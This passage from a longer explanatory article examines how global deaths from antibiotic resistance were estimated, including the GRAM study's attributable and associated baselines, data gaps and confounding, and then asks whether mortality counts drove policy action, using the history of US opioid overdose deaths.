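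If laboratories close, reported resistance might rise for that reason alone. Suppose a country's district laboratories report 1,000 results with 10% resistance, and a specialist hospital in the capital reports 140 with 36%. The national figure is 13%. If the district laboratories run out of supplies and stop testing, the national figure rises to 36%, even though resistance among patients has not changed.

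Any such change would take time to appear in WHO's estimates. WHO seems not to have published global resistance estimates for any year after 2023, and it was still quoting the 2023 figure in November 2026. *GLASS guide on use of national data on antimicrobial use* (WHO, 2025) is newer but deals with how countries use antibiotics. The 2023 results came out in October 2025, so at the same pace the results for 2026, the year the Fleming Fund closed, would appear in late 2028.

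## How global deaths from antibiotic resistance were estimated

Suppose a woman with cancer catches a bloodstream infection in hospital. The bacteria resist the first antibiotic her doctors give her, and she dies a week later. Her death will probably be recorded as a cancer death, because cancer started the events that led to it. *The burden of sepsis-associated mortality in the United States* explains that sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can be a necessary step on the way to death without being listed as the underlying cause. For the same reason, *Insights of SEDRIC, the Surveillance and Epidemiology of Drug-Resistant Infections Consortium* warns that counts based on cause-of-death codes are probably much too low. Resistance is even harder to find because, as *Global disease burden due to antibiotic resistance* notes, coders rarely use the ICD-10 codes for it.

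Better certificates would not fully solve the problem. Some patients die with a resistant infection that no drug would have cured, and according to the same review, treatment can also fail against susceptible bacteria, which the drug can kill. Resistance killed the woman only if she would have survived the same infection with susceptible bacteria. Nobody can observe that for a single patient, so researchers compare groups of patients and apply the difference to an estimated number of infections.

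The best-known estimate appeared in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019*, published in *The Lancet* in January 2022. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project produced the study, and the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Britain's Fleming Fund funded it. The study used 471 million records and isolates to produce estimates for 204 countries and territories, including 19 with no data.

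### From all deaths to resistant infections

The GRAM researchers started with the Global Burden of Disease study's estimate of all deaths in each country and narrowed it down in steps. The figures at the end of each step are for an invented country with 100,000 deaths a year.

1. They estimated how many deaths involved infection. These were all deaths with an infectious underlying cause, plus deaths from causes such as cancer or injury in which the patient died through sepsis. The data for this step included 121 million deaths with several causes on record. In the invented country, 20,000 deaths involve infection.
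2. They divided these deaths among 12 types of infection, such as pneumonia and bloodstream infection, and a remainder. Bloodstream infections account for 5,000 of the 20,000.
3. They estimated which pathogen was responsible, from 157 million isolates and cases in 118 countries. Some sources covered only patients who died and others covered everyone who fell ill, so the researchers used each pathogen's fatality rate to convert between the two. *E. coli* causes 1,000 of the 5,000 deaths.
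4. They estimated the share of infections that were resistant, from 52.8 million isolates and for 88 pairs of pathogen and drug. Where a country had few isolates or none, a model filled the gap from other places and years and from national characteristics such as antibiotic consumption. The share here is 40%.
5. They estimated how much resistance raised the risk of death, from studies of 511,870 patients whose test results and outcomes were known. A patient with a resistant infection is 1.5 times as likely to die as one with a susceptible infection.

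### Two baselines

The last two steps turn the 1,000 *E. coli* deaths into two very different numbers. Suppose 5,000 people in the country had the infection. One in six of the 3,000 with susceptible bacteria died, and one in four of the 2,000 with resistant bacteria died, so each group had 500 deaths.

Attributable deaths are those that would have been avoided if the same people had fallen ill but all the bacteria had been susceptible to antibiotics. One in six of the 2,000 patients, or 333, would still have died, so 167 of the 500 deaths are attributable to resistance. Associated deaths are those that would have been avoided if the 2,000 patients had had no infection at all, so all 500 count, including the 167.

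The general formula for the attributable share of a pathogen's deaths is:

attributable fraction = R(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + R(RR − 1))

R is the share of infections that are resistant and RR is the relative risk of death. With R at 0.4 and RR at 1.5, R(RR − 1) is 0.2, and 0.2 ÷ 1.2 is 16.7%. The associated share is the proportion of deaths in which the infection was resistant:

associated fraction = (R × RR) ÷ (1 + R(RR − 1))

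This comes to 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 50%. It is higher than the 40% of infections that are resistant, because resistant infections kill more often. The table keeps R at 0.4 and changes only the relative risk.

| Relative risk of death | Attributable deaths per 1,000 | Associated deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 400 |
| 1.1 | 38 | 423 |
| 1.5 | 167 | 500 |
| 2.0 | 286 | 571 |

The number of deaths associated with resistance depends very little on how dangerous resistance is. Even if resistant infections were no deadlier than others, 400 of the 1,000 deaths would be associated with resistance. The calculation also assumes that everyone who died with a resistant infection would have lived if they had not been infected, which is doubtful for a patient already close to death from cancer.

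The GRAM researchers published both numbers because they did not know what would happen if resistance disappeared. Susceptible infections might replace the resistant ones, or some of the infections might never occur. Evidence on methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) suggests that resistant infections do not simply replace susceptible ones, though other bacteria may differ. The researchers therefore expect the true burden to lie between the two figures. They consider the no-infection baseline better for judging vaccines, which prevent both kinds of infection, and the susceptible baseline probably better for judging more careful use of antibiotics.

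### Resistance to several drugs

Many bacteria resist more than one drug, and separate calculations for each drug would count some deaths twice. To avoid this, the researchers sorted each pathogen into resistance profiles, one for every combination of drugs that it could resist. They estimated how common each profile was from isolates that laboratories had tested against several drugs. A profile's relative risk was the highest of the risks for its individual drugs:

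fraction for one profile = R(RR − 1) for that profile ÷ (1 + the sum of R(RR − 1) over all profiles)

Suppose 20% of infections resist only drug A, with a relative risk of 1.5, and 10% resist only drug B, with a relative risk of 2. Another 10% resist both and are also assigned a relative risk of 2. For each group, the share of infections multiplied by the added risk (the relative risk minus 1) is 0.1. Dividing this by 1.3, which is 1 plus the sum of the three products, attributes 77 of every 1,000 deaths to each group, or 231 in total. The researchers would then split the 77 deaths from doubly resistant infections in proportion to each drug's added risk, giving 26 to drug A and 51 to drug B.

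Using only the highest risk probably makes the estimate too low, as the researchers acknowledge. A patient whose infection resists both drugs has fewer treatments left than one whose infection resists only drug B.

### The results for 2019

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* reports 1.27 million attributable deaths (95% uncertainty interval 0.911 to 1.71 million) and 4.95 million associated deaths (3.62 to 6.57 million). Pneumonia and other chest infections, bloodstream infections and abdominal infections accounted for 79% of the attributable deaths. Six bacteria, led by *E. coli*, caused 929,000 attributable deaths. Methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) was the only combination of pathogen and drug resistance that caused more than 100,000.

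Dividing attributable deaths by associated deaths gives a rough idea of the relative risk (RR) behind the two totals. For a single pathogen, this ratio equals 1 − 1/RR. The global ratio is about 26%, which corresponds to a typical relative risk of 1.35. This means about one in four people who died with a resistant infection would have survived if the infection had been susceptible to antibiotics.

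Western sub-Saharan Africa had the highest rate of deaths attributable to resistance, 27.3 per 100,000 people, and Australasia had the lowest, 6.5. Resistance accounted for a smaller percentage of infection deaths in sub-Saharan Africa than in any other large region, but so many more people died of infections there that its death rate from resistance was still the highest.

Resistance would have ranked third among the world's causes of death by the associated count, after ischaemic heart disease and stroke, and twelfth by the attributable count, ahead of HIV and malaria. These rankings are not like-for-like comparisons, because each death is listed under a single underlying cause, so deaths involving resistance are already counted under pneumonia, cancer and other causes.

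### How much was measured

The 471 million records came mostly from rich countries. The table shows how many records the GRAM researchers had for three parts of the calculation in five of their 21 regions.

| Region | Deaths with detail on sepsis and type of infection | Tests for the share resistant | Tests linked to whether the patient died |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income North America | 84,520,574 | 32,205,001 | 14,071,025 |
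| Western Europe | 10,599,906 | 18,909,732 | 932,016 |
| South Asia | 54 | 1,413,840 | 97,131 |
| Western sub-Saharan Africa | 83 | 369,482 | 14,880 |
| Central sub-Saharan Africa | 0 | 40,243 | 0 |

The most detailed data on type of infection came from only 16 countries. The researchers say they needed these data mainly for sepsis deaths with another underlying cause, such as cancer. If the underlying cause was an infection, they took the type directly from the Global Burden of Disease estimates. This makes the small number of countries less of a problem, but those estimates are also partly modelled in countries where few deaths are certified.

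The data on added risk are a bigger concern. High-income North America supplied 87% of the tests that researchers could link to a patient's outcome, and all of sub-Saharan Africa supplied about 0.1%. Because these data were so sparse, the researchers assumed that each pair of pathogen and drug had the same relative risk in every country, at every age and for every type of infection. They thought this might make the estimate too low for poorer countries, where doctors have fewer alternative drugs. They could not tell whether the assumption about types of infection would make the estimate too high or too low, but suspected it might be too high.

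They also lacked resistance data for 2019 and used 2018 levels instead, which matters much less. If resistance in the invented country had risen by a tenth, from 40% to 44%, attributable deaths would have been 180 instead of 167. Selective testing could cause a larger error. At a relative risk of 1.5, measuring resistance as 36% instead of 10%, as in the earlier district example, would raise estimated attributable deaths from 48 to 153 per 1,000. To correct for this, the researchers adjusted figures from specialist hospitals to bring them into line with those from other hospitals, but they could not classify many of the hospitals and accept that some bias probably remains.

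The uncertainty intervals account for only some of the possible error. To calculate them, the researchers ran the model 1,000 times with inputs drawn from their estimated ranges and discarded the most extreme 5% of results. They also tested parts of the model on data they had held back. But every run used the same assumption about relative risk, so the intervals do not show how much the total would change if that assumption were wrong.

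### Were the patients already sicker?

Patients with resistant infections often differ from other patients in ways that affect their survival. They may have spent weeks in intensive care and taken several courses of antibiotics. In a hypothetical hospital, 40% of very ill patients and 10% of other patients die, whether or not their infections are resistant. If 60% of patients with resistant infections were very ill beforehand, compared with 30% of those with susceptible infections, the death rates would be 28% and 19%. Comparing these rates would give a relative risk of about 1.5, even though resistance caused no deaths.

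This is confounding, and it is a central problem for the attributable estimate. The GRAM researchers adjusted the relative risks for age, diagnosis on admission, site of infection, and whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Those factors capture some of the difference between patients but do not directly measure how ill they were. *Multidrug Resistance, Antimicrobial Therapy, and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Healthcare-Associated Infections*, a study of 192 patients, found a strong link between multidrug resistance and death after adjusting for age, ventilation and surgery. It also warns that severity of illness can confound research of this kind.

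In published hospital studies, antibiotic resistance is associated with a higher risk of death. AMR Insights' *The prevalence and risk of mortality associated with antimicrobial resistance* (2025) summarises a review of 34 studies with more than 20,000 patients, which found an adjusted relative risk of death of 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.87). None of the studies came from Africa, the Middle East, Russia or India.

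Two studies in poorer countries did not find that resistance increased deaths. Aiken, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality associated with third-generation cephalosporin resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, followed patients at eight African hospitals. Patients with a bloodstream infection caused by Enterobacterales, a group of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*, were far more likely to die than patients without one, but resistance made no detectable difference. Hopkins, Tosas-Auguet and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality and Length of Stay Associated With Community-Acquired Escherichia coli*, found similar results at 19 sites in nine African and Asian countries. Among patients with *E. coli* in the blood, 36 of 177 with resistant strains died (20.3%), compared with 30 of 152 with susceptible strains (19.7%). Among patients with *S. aureus*, the death rate was slightly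 lower for those with the resistant form, MRSA.

The *E. coli* result is surprising given how the patients were treated. At most 57 of the 177 patients with resistant strains received a first antibiotic suited to their strain, so at least 120 started on a drug that probably did not work. Their doctors may have switched drugs in time, or the patients' general condition may have mattered more than the antibiotic.

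But the study was too small to rule out a substantial effect. After adjustment, patients with resistant *E. coli* had 1.47 times the risk of dying of those with susceptible *E. coli*, with a confidence interval from 0.57 to 3.79, which includes both no effect and the 1.35 implied by the global totals. Hopkins and colleagues had also adjusted for whether the first antibiotic was suitable. Since resistance kills largely by making that antibiotic fail, this adjustment could remove part of the effect they were trying to measure, but it can't explain why the unadjusted death rates were so close.

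In August 2026 a larger study, ACORN-HAI, suggested the opposite. A team led from the National University of Singapore followed 9,496 patients in 41 Asian hospitals who had caught a bloodstream infection there or developed pneumonia on a ventilator. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* reports that 37.7% of patients with resistant infections died within 28 days, compared with 30.0% of patients with susceptible infections. The researchers adjusted for severity of illness, underlying disease, admission to intensive care and other factors. They concluded that resistance accounted for 19.8% of deaths from these infections, compared with 10.5% in the earlier modelling.

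CIDRAP's *Study highlights ‘substantial’ burden of drug-resistant hospital infections in Asia* reports that, applied to Asia as a whole, this gives about 250,000 attributable deaths a year, compared with 130,000 from the GRAM study. Dividing each number of deaths by its percentage gives almost the same total for these infections, around 1.25 million, so the researchers seem to have applied their own percentage to a total close to the modelled one rather than counted deaths afresh. The hospitals studied may also not represent their countries, as AMR.Solutions (2026), a newsletter on antibiotic development, notes in an otherwise enthusiastic account.

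ACORN-HAI found little or no difference in mortality between resistant and susceptible infections in high-income countries. Canadian data also suggest a small effect. *The Burden of Antimicrobial Resistant Bacteremia in Ontario* covers the whole province over five years and attributes 869 deaths from bloodstream infections to resistance, or 1.2 per 100,000 people a year. The GRAM estimate for such infections worldwide was 4.8 per 100,000. The Ontario paper gives a confidence interval of 0.7 to 17.6 for its yearly rate, but that range fits the five-year total, and the interval for one year would be about 0.1 to 3.5.

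Together, these studies make a single relative risk for all patients hard to defend. Resistance appears to raise the risk of death most for patients infected in hospital in poorer countries, where effective alternative drugs may be unavailable. It raises the risk less in rich countries, and perhaps only a little for patients in poorer countries who were infected before admission, though the evidence on this last group is still thin. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel in the global total, but not in the estimate for a particular country or type of infection.

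### Earlier figures: 700,000 and 10 million

Before 2022, most discussions of resistance relied on two figures from the Review on Antimicrobial Resistance, commissioned by the British government and led by the economist Jim O'Neill. The review put deaths from resistance at 700,000 in 2014 and warned of 10 million a year by 2050. According to *Hospitalisations with infections related to antimicrobial-resistant bacteria*, that would make resistance the world's leading cause of death, with 390,000 deaths a year in Europe alone.

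The review considered only three bacteria (*E. coli*, *S. aureus* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*), along with tuberculosis, HIV and malaria. *Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing of Antimicrobial Peptides to Better Predict Efficacy* describes the forecast as a set of scenarios for rising resistance and economic growth. *New Antibiotics for Multidrug-Resistant Bacterial Strains* explains that, for the bacteria, the modellers multiplied the number of bloodstream infections by resistance rates from a European surveillance network. However, most of the deaths they forecast would occur outside Europe.

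de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, agreed that resistance was a serious problem but objected to the precision of these numbers. The number of infections, the share that were resistant and the added risk of death were all uncertain, and the published totals did not make this clear. They considered it "of questionable utility" to model the future from unreliable estimates of the present, and called for surveillance of whole populations instead. De Kraker later worked on the African cohort study with Aiken and colleagues, which measured one of the missing quantities directly.

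The estimates of 700,000 and 1.27 million cover different sets of pathogens, so the difference between them does not show that deaths nearly doubled in five years. The GRAM study covered 23 pathogens, most of which the review had left out, and excluded HIV and malaria. For the four pathogens in both studies, the GRAM researchers estimated 670,000 deaths in 2019. That figure is not directly comparable with the review's 700,000, which also includes deaths from HIV and malaria.

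A comparison with European data is more informative. For 11 pairs of pathogen and drug, Cassini and colleagues estimated about 30,000 deaths in the European Union in 2015, and the GRAM model gave 23,100 (interval 14,600 to 34,600) for western and central Europe. The older estimate should be somewhat higher because it mixed the two baselines. This is reassuring about the method in places with good data, where the model has the fewest gaps to fill.

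### Estimates from 1990 to 2021 and the forecast to 2050

In September 2024, Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues published a longer series of estimates in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*. For 2021, they estimated 1.14 million attributable and 4.71 million associated deaths, as quoted in *Systematic review on genomic insights into antimicrobial resistance in ESKAPE pathogens*. These figures are lower than the earlier ones for 2019, but that alone is not evidence that deaths fell. The new study covered 22 pathogens and 84 pathogen–drug pairs instead of 23 and 88, and the difference is well within the uncertainty intervals of the earlier estimates.

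*The Global Impact of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance* reports that deaths from resistance among children under five had fallen by more than half since 1990, while those among people over 70 had risen by 80%. These deaths depend on how many people get serious infections as well as on how resistant the bacteria are. If vaccination halves the number of children who die of pneumonia, it also halves the number of those deaths attributable to resistance, even if the bacteria are just as resistant as before. An ageing population will have more deaths from resistance because old people get more serious infections.

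Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million attributable and 8.22 million associated deaths in 2050. Attributable deaths would grow by about 1.8% a year from 2021. A rise from 700,000 deaths in 2014 to 10 million in 2050 would require growth of 7.7% a year. Even the new forecast for associated deaths is below 10 million.

The old forecast is still cited even though it has been replaced. *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections* cites 1.14 million attributable deaths in 2021, a possible 10 million a year by 2050, and a projected increase of 69.6% between 2022 and 2050, all in one paragraph. An increase of 69.6% would bring the annual total to only about 1.9 million.

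The figure most often quoted now is 39 million deaths, as in the headline of Shetty's *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* (2026). This total covers the 26 years from 2025 to 2050, or about 1.5 million deaths a year, and counts only attributable deaths. EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026) gives 33.0 million as the low end of the range and the study's reference scenario as the source of the forecast.

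Readers still see the two baselines presented confusingly. An AI-generated summary above The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) attributes over a million deaths in 2021 to resistance, then links it to "4.7 million others". The 4.7 million already include the first million, so adding the figures would count those deaths twice.

The number of attributable deaths also differs from the number that a policy could prevent. In *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (2026), Singer and colleagues used over 30 million isolates from 114 countries to estimate how resistance varies with antibiotic use. They calculated that 10% lower use worldwide would be associated with about 38,000 fewer attributable deaths a year, roughly 3% of the total. Their estimate relies on comparisons between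 whole countries, so other national differences could distort it. But it suggests that using fewer antibiotics would prevent only a small part of the attributable total in the near term. In places where many people cannot get antibiotics at all, restricting them could increase deaths.

### What a model can establish without local data

The claim that resistance kills hundreds of thousands of people a year holds even without the weakest data. Removing sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia from the GRAM estimate would still leave about 620,000 attributable deaths. Doing so assumes that resistance added nothing to the risk of death in either region, which is a harsher assumption than the recent studies justify. The exact total and the ranking of countries are much less certain.

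For a country with no isolates, the estimate is a prediction based on data from similar places. This is useful to a health minister who would otherwise assume that no data meant no problem, but it cannot reveal a change specific to that country. If resistance there doubled while resistance in neighbouring countries, antibiotic sales and the other inputs stayed the same, the estimate would not change, and the rise that surveillance should detect would go unnoticed.

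The model is also a poor guide to whether a policy has worked. The GRAM researchers used antibiotic consumption to predict resistance, so if a country with no isolates cut its consumption, its estimated resistance would tend to fall whether or not actual resistance did. A minister could then cite the lower estimate as proof of success, even though no patients had been tested.

Fairly small local studies could replace some of these predictions. A representative sample of 140 infections is enough to distinguish 10% resistance from 36%. Measuring the added risk of death takes far more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 20% to 27% (a relative risk of 1.35), investigators would need about 570 patients with resistant infections and 570 with susceptible ones. Hopkins and colleagues found 329 *E. coli* bloodstream infections in 22,802 admissions with a blood culture.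 At that rate, a single country would need nearly 80,000 such admissions to measure the added risk for one pathogen, so most countries will have to keep relying on estimates from studies that pool patients across borders.

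## Whether better counts led to recognition and action

The belief that people must measure a slow-burn harm before they can recognise it combines three claims. Different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Counts are necessary for recognition | Officials accept that a harm is real, large and growing before anyone has counted it |
| Counts are sufficient for recognition | A sound count reaches those able to act, and for years they do not accept it |
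| Counts make recognition faster or the response better aimed | Officials respond as quickly and as well when the count is late or poor, or a count leads them to the wrong target |

Timing alone is weak evidence that a count led to action. If a government acts a year after a report appears, the report may have prompted it, but so may newspapers, police or bereaved families. A document in which an official cites the report's count is better evidence, especially if the count is the basis for something such as a target. Even then, the official may be citing it to defend a decision already made.

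### Action on OxyContin before a national count

American officials began to act on prescription opioids years before the main national studies of the deaths appeared. OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, went on sale in 1996. GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, dates the first news reports of abuse to early 2000. People were crushing the tablets to get the whole dose at once. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put its strongest safety warning on the label in July 2001, and committees of both houses of Congress held hearings that winter.

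GAO tried to find out whether abuse was worst where sales had grown most, but gave up because the data on abuse were "not reliable, comprehensive, or timely". The five databases it listed for monitoring abuse did not include the national file of death certificates.

By December 2001, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had attributed 117 deaths in 31 states to OxyContin over two years and named it as the likely cause of 179 more, according to California Healthline's *DEA Head Blames OxyContin Manufacturer for Abuse of Drug*. In 2000 and 2001, American death certificates listed an opioid painkiller in nearly 10,000 deaths. The DEA's figure was bound to be smaller because it covered only one brand, but counting by brand also made the harm look like the misuse of a single product.

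Congress and the FDA accepted that the harm was real, and took it seriously, without good mortality statistics. They relied on news reports, police testimony and a partial count, which gave them little basis for judging the size of the harm.

### Matching deaths to sales

Before 1999, the national death file could not be used to tell heroin deaths from opioid painkiller deaths. The United States was still using the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose poisoning codes did not separate the two. In 1999 it switched to ICD-10, which has separate codes for them.

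Paulozzi, Budnitz and Xi (2006), in *Increasing deaths from opioid analgesics in the United States*, used the new codes to compare deaths with sales. They counted accidental overdose deaths whose certificates listed each type of opioid in 1999 and 2002. For sales, they used the DEA's records of how many kilograms of each drug manufacturers and distributors had supplied. A kilogram of fentanyl is far stronger than a kilogram of codeine, so they converted every drug into the amount of morphine that would relieve the same pain:

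morphine equivalent = kilograms sold × 30 ÷ dose (in mg) that matches 30 mg of morphine

The matching dose of methadone is 4 mg, so the 7,913 kg distributed in 2002 equalled about 59,350 kg of morphine. The table shows how much deaths and sales grew between 1999 and 2002. A death involving two types of opioid is counted under both.

| Type of opioid | Growth in deaths | Growth in sales |
|---|---|---|
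| Oxycodone, hydrocodone, morphine and similar | 57% | 70% |
| Methadone | 213% | 175% through pharmacies and similar outlets; 43% through addiction treatment programmes |
| Fentanyl and other synthetics | 104% | 118% |
| All types | 95% | 76% |

The methadone figures were the most useful for policy. Methadone treats both pain and heroin addiction. Deaths had grown roughly in line with pharmacy sales, which pointed to doctors who prescribed it for pain rather than to the addiction clinics, which officials might otherwise have blamed.

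Two years of national totals cannot prove that sales caused the deaths. Paulozzi and colleagues acknowledged that drug abuse might have been rising for social reasons, and that some of the dead might otherwise have used heroin or cocaine. They also considered whether publicity about OxyContin had led medical examiners to test for opioids more often, but that could not explain why deaths had doubled from other synthetic opioids, which had received little publicity. The dead were mostly middle-aged men, whereas patients with chronic pain are more often women and older. Many of the dead had therefore probably misused the drugs rather than taken them as prescribed.

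### When the signal was in the data

The rise was detectable in the records long before 2006. *Increase in Fatal Poisonings Involving Opioid Analgesics in the United States, 1999-2006* (Warner, Chen and Makuc, 2009), an official brief, gives yearly totals that include suicides and deaths of undetermined intent. Deaths involving opioid painkillers rose from 4,041 in 1999 to 4,419 in 2000. By the square-root rule, if only chance were at work, the 2000 figure would usually fall between about 3,916 and 4,166, so that one-year rise was already too large to be chance. By 2001 the total was 5,538, up 37% in two years.

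Better recording does not explain the rise either. Ruhm found that certifiers named a drug less often in 2008 than in 1999. Still, an analyst in 2002 would have had only two years of comparable data and might reasonably have waited for a third.

The study by Paulozzi and colleagues appeared in July 2006, three and a half years after the last deaths it covered. Peer review and publication took less than one of those years. Meanwhile, annual deaths involving opioid painkillers rose from 7,475 in 2002 to 10,947 in 2005, and reached 13,755 in 2006. The delay in certifying individual overdoses explains only part of the wait, because someone also had to decide to study the deaths.

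### Five years of published warnings

CDC's *Unintentional Poisoning Deaths* (2007) reported that the death rate from accidental poisoning rose by 62.5% between 1999 and 2004, and attributed the rise mainly to prescription painkillers. The brief by Warner and colleagues reported that deaths involving opioid painkillers rose from 4,000 in 1999 to 13,800 in 2006. CDC's *Vital Signs* (November 2011) reported 14,800 such deaths in 2008 and called them an epidemic.

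| Published | Latest deaths covered | Delay | Federal action near that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 (Paulozzi and colleagues) | 2002 | 3.6 years | FDA warning about methadone for pain, November 2006 |
| February 2007 (CDC) | 2004 | 2.1 years | House hearing, October 2007 |
| September 2009 (Warner and colleagues) | 2006 | 2.7 years | White House begins work on a plan |
| November 2011 (CDC) | 2008 | 2.8 years | White House plan, published in April 2011 |

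Paulozzi presented the trends to a House subcommittee in *Trends in Unintentional Drug Poisoning Deaths*, and to the Senate in March 2008 in *Trends in Unintentional Drug Overdose Deaths* (Paulozzi, 2008). The question in the subtitle of *NASPER* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2007), the record of the House subcommittee's hearing on 24 October 2007, is why a law on prescription monitoring had not been implemented. Congress had passed the law in 2005, before the national study appeared, to support state databases that let doctors see what else a patient had been prescribed. Legislators had accepted the case for a remedy before they saw the new figures, and seeing them did not guarantee that the remedy went ahead.

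Even in 2009, Warner and colleagues wrote that a review of national health goals had identified "a lack of recognition of the extent of the problem". They also listed six federal agencies that were already taking action. So specialists knew about the deaths, but many others with power over drug policy did not.

Gil Kerlikowske became head of the White House drug policy office in 2009, after years as Seattle's police chief. At the press briefing for *Vital Signs*, he recalled that staff preparing him for his confirmation hearing had told him that drug overdoses killed more Americans than gunshots did. He had not known this, and concluded that many others did not either. He said that his office then held meetings across government, and in April 2011 it published the first comprehensive federal plan on prescription drug abuse.

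Kerlikowske's own account is the best evidence in the opioid case that a count changed an official's mind, though he gave it two years later and may have simplified events. The figure that struck him compared overdoses with a familiar danger and needed no model or long trend. Publication alone had not been enough, even locally. According to a CDC report from 2000, opiate deaths in King County, which includes Seattle, had risen by 143% between 1990 and 1999.

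The 2011 report also helped direct the response. Of the 27 states with overdose death rates above the national figure, 21 also had above-average painkiller sales, compared with only five of the other 24 (counting the District of Columbia as a state). This supported the report's advice to monitor prescribing and act against clinics that sold opioids with little medical care. But agreement on the numbers did not settle the policy. When a reporter asked why the DEA did not lower the quotas that limit opioid production, Kerlikowske replied that this would not work and might deprive patients who needed the drugs.

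Old figures also gave a misleading picture of current deaths. At the briefing, the CDC's director said that 15,000 people had died from painkiller overdoses "last year", although the figure was for 2008.

Chen, Hedegaard and Warner (2014), in *Drug-poisoning Deaths Involving Opioid Analgesics*, found that the death rate rose by 18% a year from 1999 to 2006 but by only 3% a year from 2006 to 2011. Most of that slowdown came before the White House plan, so the federal response cannot have caused it. Deaths involving methadone fell from 5,518 in 2007 to 4,418 in 2011, possibly because state insurance programmes for poor patients stopped listing it as a preferred painkiller. The comparison of deaths and sales supported targeted changes of this kind, though the dates alone do not show that the comparison prompted this one.

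Officials learned from anecdotes that people had already begun switching from painkillers to heroin. At the 2011 briefing, a Florida reporter described a drug-court judge who had seen it happen, and Kerlikowske had heard the same across the country. The federal government declared the opioid crisis a public health emergency in October 2017, eleven years after Paulozzi and colleagues published their study.

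### A single curve since 1979

By 2018, researchers could see a longer pattern. Jalal, Buchanich and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Dynamics of the Drug Overdose Epidemic in the United States, 1979-2016*, examined 599,255 accidental overdose deaths. The death rate rose from 1.13 per 100,000 people in 1979 to 16.96 in 2016, as MDedge's *Confirmed* reports. Deaths from individual drugs rose and fell irregularly, but the total followed an exponential curve closely:

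deaths per 100,000 = 10^(−0.038 + 0.032 × (year − 1978))

The overdose death rate grew by about 7.6% a year (a factor of 10^0.032), doubling roughly every nine years. About half of this growth period came before the surge in opioid prescribing in the mid-1990s. Jalal and colleagues suggested that the opioid epidemic might be part of a longer process, perhaps driven by cheaper drug supplies and social despair. They could not explain why such different drug epidemics added up to one smooth curve.

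Much of the necessary data had been in print for years. Paulozzi and colleagues plotted overdose death rates from 1979 to 2002 and described slow growth of 5.3% a year until 1990, then an epidemic with growth of 18.1% a year. A CDC issue brief, *Unintentional Drug Poisoning in the United States* (2010), charted the rates from the early 1970s to 2007 and warned that they had never been higher. Neither publication described the rise as a single curve.

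Those percentages exaggerate how much growth accelerated, because each is the total growth in a period divided by the number of years. With compounding, the annual rates are about 4.2% and 10.1%. From 1979 to 2002, growth averaged about 7.3% a year, very close to the rate that Jalal and colleagues later found. Extending that average to 2016 would have given a forecast of about 15 deaths per 100,000, not far below the actual 17.

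But an analyst in 2006 would have had little reason to choose that forecast over others. Extending the faster growth since 1990 gives about 22 per 100,000. A third approach projected a peak and a long decline. *Applying Farr's Law to project the drug overdose mortality epidemic* (Darakjy, Brady and colleagues, 2014) assumed that overdoses would rise and fall roughly symmetrically, as the Victorian statistician William Farr had observed in smallpox. Its death rates include suicides and other intents.

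"Applying Farr's Law to project the drug overdose mortality epidemic in the United States" divided each year's overdose deaths by the previous year's to get a growth ratio, which was 1.0786 in 2011. It then multiplied the ratio by 0.9876 for every later year, because the ratio had changed by about that factor each year, on average, since 2007. Repeatedly multiplying the ratio by a number below 1 eventually turns growth into decline, so the method guaranteed that the forecast would peak. The forecast rate peaked at 16.1 deaths per 100,000 in 2016–2017 and fell to 13.4 by 2022. The actual age-adjusted rate in 2022 was 32.6.

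By 2006, accidental overdose death rates had grown fivefold since 1979, so people could have seen the long rise, and arguably should have. But nobody could have known from the curve alone that it would continue. Jalal later told Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that leaders in addiction and drug policy dismissed the finding as a coincidence when it appeared. They were probably too quick to dismiss it, but they had some grounds for doubt because no mechanism was known.

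The curve has since proved fallible too. *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve* (Friedman, Palamar and colleagues, 2026) found that the death rate rose well above the curve in 2020–2023, then fell to 23.7 per 100,000 in 2024, just below the curve's lower bound of 24.1. According to a Cato Institute commentary, Burke and Jalal regard the pandemic years as a temporary departure and think deaths could return to the old path. They also suggest that the pandemic surge killed many of the people at highest risk, leaving fewer to die afterwards.

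Total drug deaths were a better warning than the counts for each drug. A drug policy official who watched only painkiller deaths in 2011 would have seen their growth slow to 3% a year just as heroin deaths began to climb.

### The midlife figures in Washington

Case and Deaton's paper on midlife deaths attracted far more public attention than the early opioid reports, but its effect on policy is hard to isolate. President Obama ordered more training for federal opioid prescribers on 21 October 2015, twelve days before the paper appeared. Congress passed a major addiction law in July 2016 and approved $1 billion in opioid grants that December. The paper came early enough to have influenced those laws, but overdose deaths were already a national political issue.

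Other documents do show that officials used the work. In 2019, staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee adopted the "deaths of despair" grouping and traced these deaths back to 1900. The National Institute on Aging helped fund a National Academies report on working-age mortality, published in 2021. The paper persuaded public bodies that the trend deserved investigation, but they produced studies rather than programmes, and the lack of exposure data that had limited the original research also limited theirs.

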